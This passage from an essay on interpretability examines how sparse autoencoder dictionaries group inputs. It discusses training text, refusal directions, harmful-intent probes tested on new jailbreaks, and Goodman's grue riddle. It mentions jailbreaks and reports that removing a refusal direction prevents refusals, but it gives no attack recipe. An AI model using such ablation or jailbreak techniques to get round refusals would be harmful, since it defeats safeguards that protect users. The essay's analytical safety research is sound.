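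In the chat dictionary, the latent with the largest weight fires at the end of harmful requests, on formatting tokens just before the model answers. In the web-text dictionary, the latent with the largest weight often fires at the end of the assistant's answer, and the one with the second-largest weight fires on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The web-text latent closest to the refusal direction seems to represent mentions of harm in general, and often fires on or near words such as "bomb" and "terrorists".

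Training dictionaries on different text could change which inputs count as alike. Under the web-text dictionary, a request for help building a bomb may share the "harm" latent with a news report about a bombing. Under the chat dictionary, it may share the "harmful request" latent with a request for help committing fraud. If someone has checked that the model refuses the bomb request, the chat dictionary gives a reason to expect it to refuse the fraud request too. The web-text dictionary may give no such reason, or may wrongly suggest that the model will refuse to summarise the news report.

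Kissane and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. They gave the model 100 harmful instructions while removing one latent's direction from the activations at every layer and token. Removing the chat latent's direction prevented more refusals than removing the web-text latent's, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction. This is better evidence than the chat latent's label that the model uses its direction to refuse, although they checked only a few answers to see whether the model still worked properly.

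### Why rare inputs lose their latent

Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for an SAE trained on it to use one of its limited latents for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an SAE has room for one more latent. A latent for the end of a harmful request would reduce the squared error by 4 each time it fired, and a latent for line breaks in chemistry text would reduce it by 1. If web text contains the end of a harmful request once in 100,000 tokens and a chemistry line break once in 10,000, the average reductions per token are 0.00004 and 0.0001, so training favours the chemistry latent. If chat text contains them once in 1,000 tokens and once in 100,000, the reductions are 0.004 and 0.00001, so training strongly favours the latent for harmful requests.

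The network is the same in both cases. Kissane and colleagues then trained two more SAEs on the base version of Qwen, which had not yet had chat training, and found that the training text mattered more than the version of the network for rebuilding the chat model's refusal direction. The SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat text rebuilt it better than the one trained on the chat model's own activations on web text.

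A larger dictionary might contain the missing latent, but the researchers didn't test this. They studied one small model with one type of SAE, and trained only one SAE for each combination of model and text. Some of the difference between dictionaries could therefore come from the random seed, although the difference appeared with both the chat and the base model.

Their target may also be too simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds different directions for different kinds of refusal and non-compliance, although strengthening any of them increases refusals in much the same way. A dictionary that matches one refusal direction poorly might match another better.

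### Text the model wrote itself

If the groups depend on the training text, one option is to train the dictionary on text the model generates. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) gave each model only the token that marks the start of a text and let it write from there, usually collecting about 100 million tokens. They suspected that SAEs trained on text unfamiliar to the model learn latents that describe the text rather than the model, and that this contributes to the disagreement between SAEs trained with different seeds.

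They trained SAEs from two seeds on each kind of text and measured the share of latents whose decoder directions matched, again with a threshold of 0.7. For two Pythia models, they compared the models' own text with three collections of instructions and answers.

| Training text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own text | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Alpaca | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct | 71.3% | 22.1% |
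| FLAN | 61.1% | 12.8% |

The differences among the first three results for the smaller model are too small to interpret with only two seeds. The advantage of using a model's own text is clearer for the larger model. Text from the other Pythia model gave lower agreement in both cases, even though both models were trained on the same data.

Cho and colleagues found no such advantage over web text. In all five models they tested, SAEs trained on The Pile agreed better between seeds than SAEs trained on the model's own text. In four of the five, the model's own text gave the lowest agreement of the three kinds of text compared. So the evidence that self-generated text makes dictionaries more stable applies only to comparisons with instruction text.

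Cho and colleagues think web text is varied enough to cover what these models have learned, while their generated text may have been too narrow. For example, the first words of Gemma 2B's texts used only 0.4 percent of its vocabulary. Cho and colleagues suggest choosing the first word more evenly or sampling more randomly. But the researcher would then have more choices to make, and a subject that a model seldom raises by itself would still be rare in the training text.

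However, SAEs trained on the models' own text did better at classifying texts in 12 of 18 comparisons. In five of seven models, they also had a smaller share of "fake features", Cho and colleagues' term for latents that fire on more than 10 percent of random token sequences. So the training text that gives the most agreement between seeds doesn't always give the most useful dictionary.

### One neuron, three apparent meanings

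Even with a fixed dictionary, an analyst who reads only one kind of text can misjudge what a group has in common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found this problem with neurons before SAEs became popular. It studied the activations that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, produces for whole sentences.

The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. In the top sentences from novels, characters took something out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. An analyst with only one of these collections could have given the neuron a clear label that would have been useless for the other two.

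The researchers looked for such patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained the sentences that most strongly activated some direction or a random sample. Two people both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, 82 percent of those for random directions, and 14 percent of the random samples. Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the study's four text collections.

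Their main explanation is that sentences from different collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, where nearby sentences tend to be alike. Suppose a neuron's activation is the first coordinate, the Quora sentences with the highest values are near $(3, 4)$, and those from novels are near $(3, -4)$. Both sets score about 3 on the neuron, and each looks coherent because its members are close together. But the two sets are 8 units apart, so they may have nothing recognisable in common.

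Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked for directions that kept their meaning across collections. They sorted each collection's sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. This happened for 23 to 30 percent of the pairs of neurons and words in any single collection, but for only 1.9 percent in all four. The 1.9 percent is still far above chance, since five random values have a one in 60 chance of steadily rising or falling, and four independent sets have a chance of about one in 13 million of all doing so. Some directions therefore keep their meaning, but an analyst who finds a pattern in one collection shouldn't assume that it holds in the others.

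SAEs partly reduce this problem because a latent can be off throughout a collection, which shows the analyst that its group has no members there. A neuron gives every sentence a score, so every collection has a top ten. But SAE labels can still fail on new text, as they did on Karne's Serbian sentences. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that a latent automatically labeled as names of researchers and scientific authors identified inputs about Italy almost perfectly.

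Kissane and colleagues interpreted the latents of both their dictionaries using the same four million tokens of chat text. This makes the comparison fair for chat, but some latents from the web-text dictionary that looked obscure in chat might have had clear themes on web pages. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) points out that changing the text can also change what a latent does. If someone finds a latent in text where gender and profession usually go together, an edit that uses that latent may fail on text where they don't.

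### Harmful intent behind new jailbreaks

Researchers can test more directly whether groups carry over by training a classifier on one kind of input and trying it on another. If latents represent properties that the network uses, a classifier built on a few of them should be less likely to rely on accidental differences among the training examples. A linear probe can use the whole activation, so it has more opportunity to pick up such differences.

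In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this idea in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They trained classifiers to recognise harmful intent from the activations of Gemma 2 9B IT, a chat model. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. They also added harmless tasks that looked harmful, such as counting the words in a harmful request.

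The classifiers were trained on 4,046 examples. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with two jailbreaks and two harmless disguises that had not appeared in training. The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new prompts. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

No single latent worked as well, even on the training data. Classifiers with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did almost perfectly on other prompts of the same kind. But they did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new kinds of prompt, which was the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had expected.

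The original SAEs were trained on the chat model's activations on web text formatted as user messages, but not on real conversations. Further training on conversations improved the classifiers and closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs entirely on conversations worked about equally well, and adding the prompts used to train the classifiers made no clear difference. These results support Kissane and colleagues' finding that chat text helps, but suggest that unsuitable training text explains only part of the gap.

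Smith and colleagues tested whether the SAEs lost relevant information by training linear probes on the reconstructions. The table shows how much lower these probes scored than probes trained on the original activations.

| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| With further training on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

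The loss was roughly 16 to 27 times as large on new kinds of prompt as on new prompts of a familiar kind. An analyst who checked the reconstructions only on familiar kinds of prompt would have seen almost no problem.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because Smith and colleagues had used them to clean the data. They found by looking at latents, for instance, that the harmless examples included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions. Without this cleaning, the linear probe might have learned to recognise questions and done worse on the new prompts. They also think even a perfect SAE might not beat the probe, since harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few properties the network represents. They nevertheless decided to put less effort into SAE research, partly because other groups had reported similar failures.

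### "Living room" in French

Kantamneni and colleagues tested a much wider range of tasks, using 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one statement follows from another. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average strengths differed most between the two answers, then trained a classifier on them. They compared these classifiers with ones trained in five ways on the original activations of Gemma-2-9B.

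They mainly tested whether adding SAE classifiers to a researcher's existing methods improves performance. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data, then measured its performance on separate test data. When they included SAE classifiers, they chose one for 14 of the 113 datasets, but average test performance fell slightly. SAEs also gave no consistent advantage when training data were scarce, when one answer was much more common than the other, or when some labels were wrong.

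Eight tests used shifted data, including sentences in another language and cartoon characters in place of historical figures. A linear probe again did better than the SAE classifier on average. In the task of detecting the phrase "living room", a latent for mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all, and none of the translations into 15 languages activated it as strongly as the English did.

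An analyst would have expected a latent labeled "mentions of living rooms" to work in French. Absorption could explain why it didn't, but the researchers didn't test whether a more specific latent fired on the French phrase instead.

They considered another possible explanation, that the classifiers relied on latents only accidentally related to the task. A language model ranked eight latents by relevance in each of three poorly performing tasks. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved two classifiers' scores on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the drops caused by the shift, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem.

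Some groups were accidental, however. One latent helped distinguish ChatGPT's text from human text, with a score of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. In this dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop and human texts more often ended with a space. A prediction based on this latent could fail on texts collected differently.

One latent fired on ungrammatical sentences, and when it disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, the labels were often wrong. The latent was more accurate on the mislabelled examples than a linear probe trained on the original labels, but the two had about the same accuracy over all the examples, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. Latents can help an analyst notice errors in human labels because an SAE learns them without seeing those labels.

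*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) compared how well probes and latents detect, from Gemma 2's activations, whether a question is answerable. Probes did better than latents within each kind of question, and latents carried over inconsistently to new kinds. This result and the living-room latent suggest that a latent's good score on one kind of input is weak evidence that its group will extend to another.

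### New combinations of familiar concepts

Linear probes may not work on every kind of new input either. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied inputs that contain familiar concepts in new combinations. They argue that superposition can make both linear probes and SAEs fail on such inputs.

The example of three features with directions 120 degrees apart shows how this can happen to a probe. Suppose exactly two of them are active at a time, each with strength 1.

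| Active features | Activation | Is feature 1 active? | Used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | yes | yes |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) | no | yes |
| 1 and 3 | (0.5, −0.87) | yes | no |

The three activations form an equilateral triangle. If a probe separates the two training activations by the widest possible margin, its boundary lies halfway between them and passes through the third activation, so the probe can't be used to tell whether feature 1 is active there. A vertical boundary would classify all three correctly, but with a narrower margin between the training activations. With more features, there may be no straight boundary that classifies every combination correctly.

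Someone who knows the three feature directions can still solve the problem. If strengths can't be negative and at most two features are active, only features 1 and 3 can produce $(0.5, -0.87)$. Sparse coding finds this answer by running a separate search for each activation. An SAE's encoder instead applies a fixed rule learned from the feature combinations in its training text.

In theory, the difference can be large. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, sparse coding could recover the active concepts from about 920 dimensions, whereas a linear method would need about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,000 dimensions, which is between the two estimates, though both are rough because the formulas leave out constant factors.

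In their experiments on artificial data, sparse coding with the true directions worked almost perfectly on new combinations, while SAEs did much worse. Replacing the SAE's encoder with sparse coding but keeping its learned directions didn't close the gap, so the main fault was in the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues found a similar problem in another test on artificial data, where three of four SAE types recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features while explaining about 71 percent of the variance.

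These results suggest a different reason for the failures that Kantamneni and colleagues found. SAEs may do badly on new inputs because current training methods learn poor directions, and a better dictionary might do well. Some results from real models support this. On Pythia-70M, sparse coding with a learned dictionary was the only unsupervised method to beat classifiers on the original activations, and on Gemma-2-2B it beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets. But these were standard classification tasks from *SAEBench*, so the results don't show whether the improvement would carry over to new jailbreaks or to another language.

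## How far the comparison with grue holds

Every emerald that people examine before $t$ and find to be green is also grue, so those emeralds can't show which word to use for the rest. Two dictionaries usually aren't related in the way "green" and "grue" are, but if they were, no test result could show which one to trust.

### Disagreement about inputs already seen

Nelson and colleagues found that two dictionaries trained from different seeds agreed on only about 23 of the 40 latents active on an input, even after pairing latents across the dictionaries. Because the dictionaries differ on text we can already examine, they are more like "green" and "heavy", which sort the observed stones differently, than like "green" and "grue", which sort them the same way.

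Test results can therefore favour one dictionary over another. Suppose one hypothesis is that a model tends to fail on the inputs in group $G$, which comes from one dictionary, and the other is that it tends to fail on group $H$, which comes from another. Each hypothesis gives a 90 percent chance of failure inside its group and 10 percent outside. An input in both groups, or in neither, leaves the odds unchanged, as the examined emeralds did. But if the model fails on an input that is in $G$ and not in $H$, the odds change by a factor of

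$$\frac{P(\text{fail}\mid G\text{ hypothesis})}{P(\text{fail}\mid H\text{ hypothesis})} = \frac{0.9}{0.1} = 9.$$

After three independent failures of this kind, even odds become 729 to 1. An analyst can find suitable inputs by running both SAEs on a large collection of text, before testing the model's behaviour on any of it. Nobody can do the same with emeralds before $t$, because "green" and "grue" differ only on stones that nobody has examined.

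Absorption comes closer to Goodman's case, because nobody can discover that the "starts with S" latent fails to fire on "short" by testing only other S words. But the competing hypotheses here are two labels for one latent, not two dictionaries. The exception also covers only a small share of S words, while "all emeralds are grue" gives the wrong colour for every unexamined emerald if those emeralds are green. And "short" is an ordinary word, so anyone who thinks of it can check it.

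The "living room" latent that didn't fire in French resembles grue in a different way. Every English example fits both "mentions a living room" and "mentions a living room in English", so collecting more English examples would never separate the two. Kantamneni and colleagues found the difference by translating the text, but they first had to think of varying the language. If a latent depends on a condition that nobody has thought to vary, the analyst is in much the same position as someone looking at emeralds before $t$.

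### Translation between dictionaries

Goodman's argument depends on exact translation between "green" and "grue", and two SAEs could in principle translate just as well. If the first reconstructs every activation perfectly, one can feed its reconstruction to the second encoder and get exactly the strengths that the second SAE would have given:

$$f'(x) = \sigma'\big(W'_{\text{enc}}(W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}) + b'_{\text{enc}}\big).$$

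Real SAEs often leave 10 to 30 percent of the variance unexplained. The translation fails wherever the second encoder depends on something the first SAE lost, such as the information about "make sure" missing from Leask and colleagues' smallest dictionary. The translation gets worse if the analyst records which latents are active but not how strongly.

These losses weaken Goodman's symmetry. A dictionary that can express a distinction another can't has an advantage, whichever vocabulary someone grew up with. This advantage rarely settles the choice between dictionaries from two seeds, since each may express distinctions the other can't. Norton's way of removing the conflict also needs a complete translation, so two dictionaries that translate only partly into each other can make predictions that really conflict.

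Changing the coordinates of the activations need not change which inputs a finished dictionary groups together. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, ask which changes to a network's activations count as mere redescription. Suppose every activation $h$ becomes $Ah + t$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix and $t$ is a fixed vector. Multiplying the decoder directions by $A$ and the encoder weights by $A^{-1}$, and adjusting the offsets, keeps every latent firing exactly as before. But an SAE trained from scratch on the new activations could find different latents, and so group inputs differently, because $A$ can make some errors longer and others shorter, and the loss depends on their lengths.

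### Descriptions, groups and predictions

The phrase "relative to the dictionary" can apply to descriptions, groups or predictions, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

Two dictionaries can use different latents to describe the same activation, so descriptions are relative to the dictionary. This is harmless by itself. Similarly, measuring a table in inches instead of centimetres changes the number but not the table's length.

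It is also well established that different dictionaries group inputs differently. But people who call groups relative often make a stronger claim, that no fact about the network makes one grouping more correct than another. This would be true if the network used several groupings equally, or used none. Disagreement between dictionaries doesn't establish it, because one or both dictionaries may be wrong, just as two thermometers can give different readings in a room that has one temperature.

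Warranted predictions are relative only if two people with the same test results can be justified in making opposite predictions, and no evidence available to both could decide between them. The weekday tilings show how this might happen. Suppose a model passes on Tuesday and fails on Thursday. Wednesday shares a latent with Tuesday in the first tiling, which suggests the model will pass on Wednesday, but with Thursday in the second, which suggests it will fail.

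An analyst who learns that another seed would have reversed the prediction has no reason to prefer either prediction, unless one of the dictionaries has a better record on other inputs. The prediction may have seemed justified only because the analyst knew just one dictionary. Testing the model on Wednesday would settle the question. Many disagreements are milder. For example, the nine-latent dictionary of coloured shapes gave no prediction about an untested blue square, so its user can accept evidence from someone with the six-latent dictionary without contradiction.

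To predict that two inputs will produce the same behaviour because they share a latent, an analyst needs evidence that inputs sharing that latent, or latents like it, tend to share the behaviour. People with other dictionaries can check that evidence too, so the choice of dictionary doesn't by itself determine which predictions are warranted. It does affect which hypotheses an analyst thinks of. For example, someone whose dictionary has no latent for "make sure" may never think of testing that phrase.

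### Success on new inputs

One external way to compare groupings is to test which predicts best on inputs that weren't used to choose them. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, explains why even success on this test can mislead. He applies Goodman's riddle to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network give the wrong answer. In a well-known case, a change invisible to people makes a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

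Researchers first thought that such networks had learned accidental details of their training images. Ilyas and colleagues cast doubt on this in 2019. Networks they trained only on adversarial images did well on new natural images. They also trained networks on images stripped of the fragile features that adversarial examples exploit, and these networks were harder to fool but less accurate on natural images. The fragile features help with prediction, even though people generally can't recognise them.

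A property that seems as strange to people as grue may still be projectible. Quine trusted the human sense of similarity because evolution had shaped it, but Buckner points out that this was only a practical reason for starting with familiar predicates. It doesn't show that unfamiliar ones will fail. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to people. Similarly, a latent without a readable label may stand for something real.

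It may also be an artifact, which Buckner treats as a third possibility besides signal and noise. A viewer can tell from a lens flare where the light was, but the flare comes partly from the camera. While he lived in Germany, Buckner had visual migraines only when he cycled through one forest on sunny days, because light flickered through the trees. A migraine therefore always meant he was in that forest, but it wasn't a feature of the forest.

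An SAE can produce artifacts in this sense. The sparsity penalty causes the latent to skip "short", yet the latent still predicts the first letter of most S words. An artifact can stop being useful when conditions change, as the migraine would on a cloudy day. Held-out tests are therefore more informative when the new inputs differ in kind from the old ones, as they did in Smith and colleagues' final test with harmful prompts.

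No set of tests covers every kind of input that might turn up later. This is Hume's problem of induction, and it affects every dictionary. Goodman's further claim, that the evidence so far can't favour either vocabulary, doesn't hold when one dictionary has already predicted better than another.

### Agreement between dictionaries

When dictionaries from many seeds contain the same group, that is a weaker reason to trust the group than it seems, because dictionaries that differ only in their seeds can share a bias. People who all learned the word "grue" from the same teachers would also agree about which stones are grue.

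Buckner recommends a method from sociology called triangulation, which means asking the same question in ways that are as different as possible. If a feature appears under many learning methods, it is less likely to be an artifact of one. He also notes that until researchers know which design choices produce which artifacts, they don't know what to vary. For SAEs, they could vary the size, the sparsity rule and the training text as well as the seed. But every SAE describes activations as sums of a few directions, so varying the SAE can't reveal an error that comes from this assumption.

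A similar dispute concerns whole models. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review evidence that models trained separately on text, images and sound arrange concepts in similar ways. In one experiment, researchers matched words to pictures without any examples of correct pairs, using only the arrangement of concepts in a language model and a vision model. They sorted pictures into ten classes with 51.1 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent by guessing. Some researchers conclude that models are approaching a fundamental structure of reality. Ramidi and Scharp reply that the similarity may instead come from the learning algorithms, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth, where people produced all the data.

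Agreement is still some evidence, however. Few latents reappeared across seeds in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 with random weights, so a shared method doesn't guarantee agreement. The reappearance of latents in the trained network must depend partly on what that network learned, even if the network doesn't use them.

### Interventions and what they remove

Buckner suggests changing a feature and seeing what else changes. If he had taken medicine to stop the migraine, nothing in the forest would have changed. By contrast, when Chanin and colleagues ablated the latent for "short", it affected the model's spelling. Analysts with different dictionaries can all observe such an effect.

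They may disagree about what the experimenter removed, though. Suppose an activation is $(1.6, 0.8)$ and the experimenter wants to remove a latent with direction $p = (1, 0)$. If the dictionary's other latent has direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, the activation is the sum of the two directions, and removing $p$ leaves $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the other latent has direction $(0, 1)$, the activation is $1.6\,p + 0.8\,(0,1)$, and removing $p$ leaves $(0, 0.8)$. The experimenter removes the same direction in both cases, but the network receives different activations because the amount of $p$ depends on what else is in the dictionary.

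Yao and colleagues find a related ambiguity in the work of Arditi and colleagues on refusal. Arditi and colleagues added a vector to activations and, separately, removed the activations' component along that vector's direction. The vector's length matters only for the first operation. Both operations worked, and Arditi and colleagues reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues don't object to either operation, but a finding about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

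It is also hard to say when an intervention has changed only its target. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) consider a model about to continue "He is my". An ideal change from male to female would move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged. They show that the usual method, adding a probe's weights to the activation, can raise the probability of unrelated words. They propose a method that, under certain assumptions, changes the unrelated probabilities as little as possible. But someone has to decide that "father" and "mother" are a pair and that "friend" is unrelated, so the standard for a clean intervention also depends on a choice of vocabulary.

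Interventions can still help compare dictionaries. Two analysts can each specify a change using the features of their own dictionary, predict what the model will do on new inputs, and check whose predictions are correct. A single success is weak evidence, since Korznikov and colleagues' edits often worked even with random decoder directions. It would be much stronger evidence if one dictionary consistently outperformed both its rival and random directions.

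### Distance depends on an inner product

Another way to avoid depending on a dictionary is to compare activations by distance. Rotating the axes doesn't change distances, but stretching them does. In the two-dimensional example, the inputs were $A=(1,0)$, $B=(0.8,0.6)$ and $C=(0,1)$, with $B$ closer to $A$ (0.63) than to $C$ (0.89). If we multiply the second coordinate by 3, the distance from $B$ to $A$ becomes 1.81 and the distance from $B$ to $C$ becomes 1.44, so $B$ is now closer to $C$. If the next layer only multiplies the coordinates by weights, dividing the second coordinate's weights by 3 gives the same results as before.

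Distances and angles both come from an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. The general form is

$$\langle u, v\rangle_M = u^\top M v,$$

where $M$ is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. The ordinary inner product uses the identity matrix, and stretching the second coordinate by 3 amounts to replacing the last 1 in that matrix with 9. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show that training doesn't determine $M$. A language model gives the next word $y$ after a text $x$ the probability

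$$P(y\mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\big),$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is its final vector for the text and $\gamma(y)$ is its vector for the word. If one replaces every $\gamma(y)$ with $A\gamma(y)$ and every $\lambda(x)$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda(x)$, all the probabilities stay the same. Training depends only on those probabilities, so it has no reason to prefer one version to the other, although distances between texts may differ.

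Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, made such changes to two small image networks. The networks' predictions stayed the same, but the ten nearest neighbours of an image, measured by cosine similarity, changed. The new and original sets of neighbours had an average Jaccard index of about 0.72, which corresponds to replacing roughly 1.6 of the ten. An analyst who groups images by similarity would get somewhat different groups from two networks that compute the same function.

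Park, Choe and Veitch propose choosing an inner product that makes two concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. Language and gender can vary independently, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show, but a change from English to French and a change from English to Russian can't. This requirement rules out most inner products, but with 4,096 dimensions, where $M$ has 8,390,656 independent entries, it still leaves 4,096 numbers free. Park, Choe and Veitch have no principle for choosing these numbers, so they use a simple option that they can calculate from the model's word vectors.

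Their rule also starts from a judgement about which concepts vary independently, and people make that judgement in their own vocabulary. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues that the perpendicular directions reported in a follow-up paper would appear in almost any space with so many dimensions. If so, finding them is weak evidence that the inner product reflects how a model organises concepts.

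Park, Nief and colleagues avoid needing a list of concepts by treating two vectors as close if they lead to similar output probabilities. This measure doesn't change when one rewrites the model with $A$, because the probabilities don't. It applies directly only to vectors that determine probabilities in the way shown above, and most SAEs describe earlier activations. The next-word probabilities can also be similar when the answers differ in a way that matters. For example, an answer that refuses a request and one that carries it out may both begin with "I". Braun and colleagues' results also suggest that a measure based on outputs may still not determine the groups.

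The choice of inner product is a more serious problem in some parts of a network than in others. Yao and colleagues discuss queries and keys, the vectors that a language model compares to decide which earlier tokens to use. It's possible to change both in ways that cancel out, so the angle between two keys depends on an arbitrary choice. These changes don't affect the residual stream, where many SAEs operate. Many models also divide each residual-stream activation by its size before using it. Rotation preserves that size, but stretching generally doesn't, so changing the next weights usually can't undo a stretch. Distances in the residual stream are therefore less arbitrary than in the final vectors, although this doesn't show that the network treats equally distant inputs as equally alike.

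Someone who studies only one model could also reply that its distances are facts about that model, even if other versions might compute the same function. Yao and colleagues accept this, but add that to make a more general claim, researchers must show that the same geometry appears in networks trained from other seeds.

### Whether there are features to find

Researchers who ask whether features are real don't always mean the same thing by "feature". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, dictionary entries and parts of circuits as current uses, and attributes the confusion to a real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that philosophers can help by making such assumptions explicit, so that researchers can tell real obstacles from problems their own way of explaining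 has created. Disagreement between seeds could be a real obstacle, if networks have no definite features, or a problem researchers have created, if single directions are only the wrong units.

Perhaps a unique set of features exists and SAEs are not yet good enough to find it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) supports belief in real features by adapting an argument about unobservable things in science. If a theory about electrons keeps making correct predictions, that would be a miracle unless something like electrons existed. Likewise, if explanations in terms of certain features keep predicting how a network will respond to new inputs and interventions, those features are probably real. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments on artificial data add a reason for patience, because SAEs failed to learn the true directions that existed in that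 data.

The argument requires SAEs to be more successful than they are yet. It also can't justify choosing one dictionary over another that predicts equally well but groups inputs differently, since at most one of them could be the unique list.

Many features could be real even if no complete list of them exists. There is good evidence that networks represent many properties as directions. The claim that the whole computation consists of such directions, each with a simple meaning, goes much further. It is hard to say which meanings are simple. For example, nothing obvious decides whether a correct list should contain "dog", "greyhound" or both. Some steps in a computation may also have no meaning in terms of the input. A program that repeats an operation may count the repetitions, and someone who looked only at the texts on which this count was high might never work out what it was for.

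A network may also use knowledge that it doesn't store as a separate item. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because it came out best in a long search through possible continuations. The program must represent its choice somewhere, but it may have no direction that represents the reason.

These possibilities matter most to someone who hopes to show that a model is safe by checking every latent. Checking an incomplete list can reveal dangerous behaviour but can't rule it out, because the behaviour may depend on something the list leaves out.

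Other researchers see dictionaries as useful ways of dividing up activations, to be chosen for a particular task. Buckner's discussion of artifacts supports this view. Lens flares are usually unwanted, but the director J. J. Abrams deliberately put hundreds of them into a *Star Trek* film, so whether something counts as an artifact can depend on what people want from it. Similarly, a dictionary that separates capital from lowercase letters may be ideal for studying spelling but get in the way of studying refusal. To predict a behaviour, researchers only need a grouping that works for that behaviour, without proving that it is the only correct one.

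Judging a dictionary by its track record resembles Goodman's appeal to entrenchment, but has an advantage: dictionaries that disagree about known inputs can have records that differ in accuracy as well as length. The drawback is that a good record on one task gives only limited support for using the dictionary on another, so the analyst may have to start again with each new kind of behaviour.

If single latents change too easily with the seed, the right units may be subspaces or curves. The best argument for subspaces comes from Yao and colleagues' analysis. An invertible linear change of coordinates can alter angles and distances, but a plane stays a plane, and a smaller subspace inside a larger one stays inside it. Curves keep some of their structure too. If we stretch the circle of weekdays into an ellipse, Tuesday still lies between Monday and Wednesday along the curve, even if it is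 now closer to one of them. Bhalla and colleagues found that dictionaries with poorly matched latents still represented similar curves, which also fits this view.

The methods for finding subspaces depend more on coordinates than the subspaces themselves do. For example, the effective rank and the main axes that Gerasimov and colleagues used both depend on an inner product.
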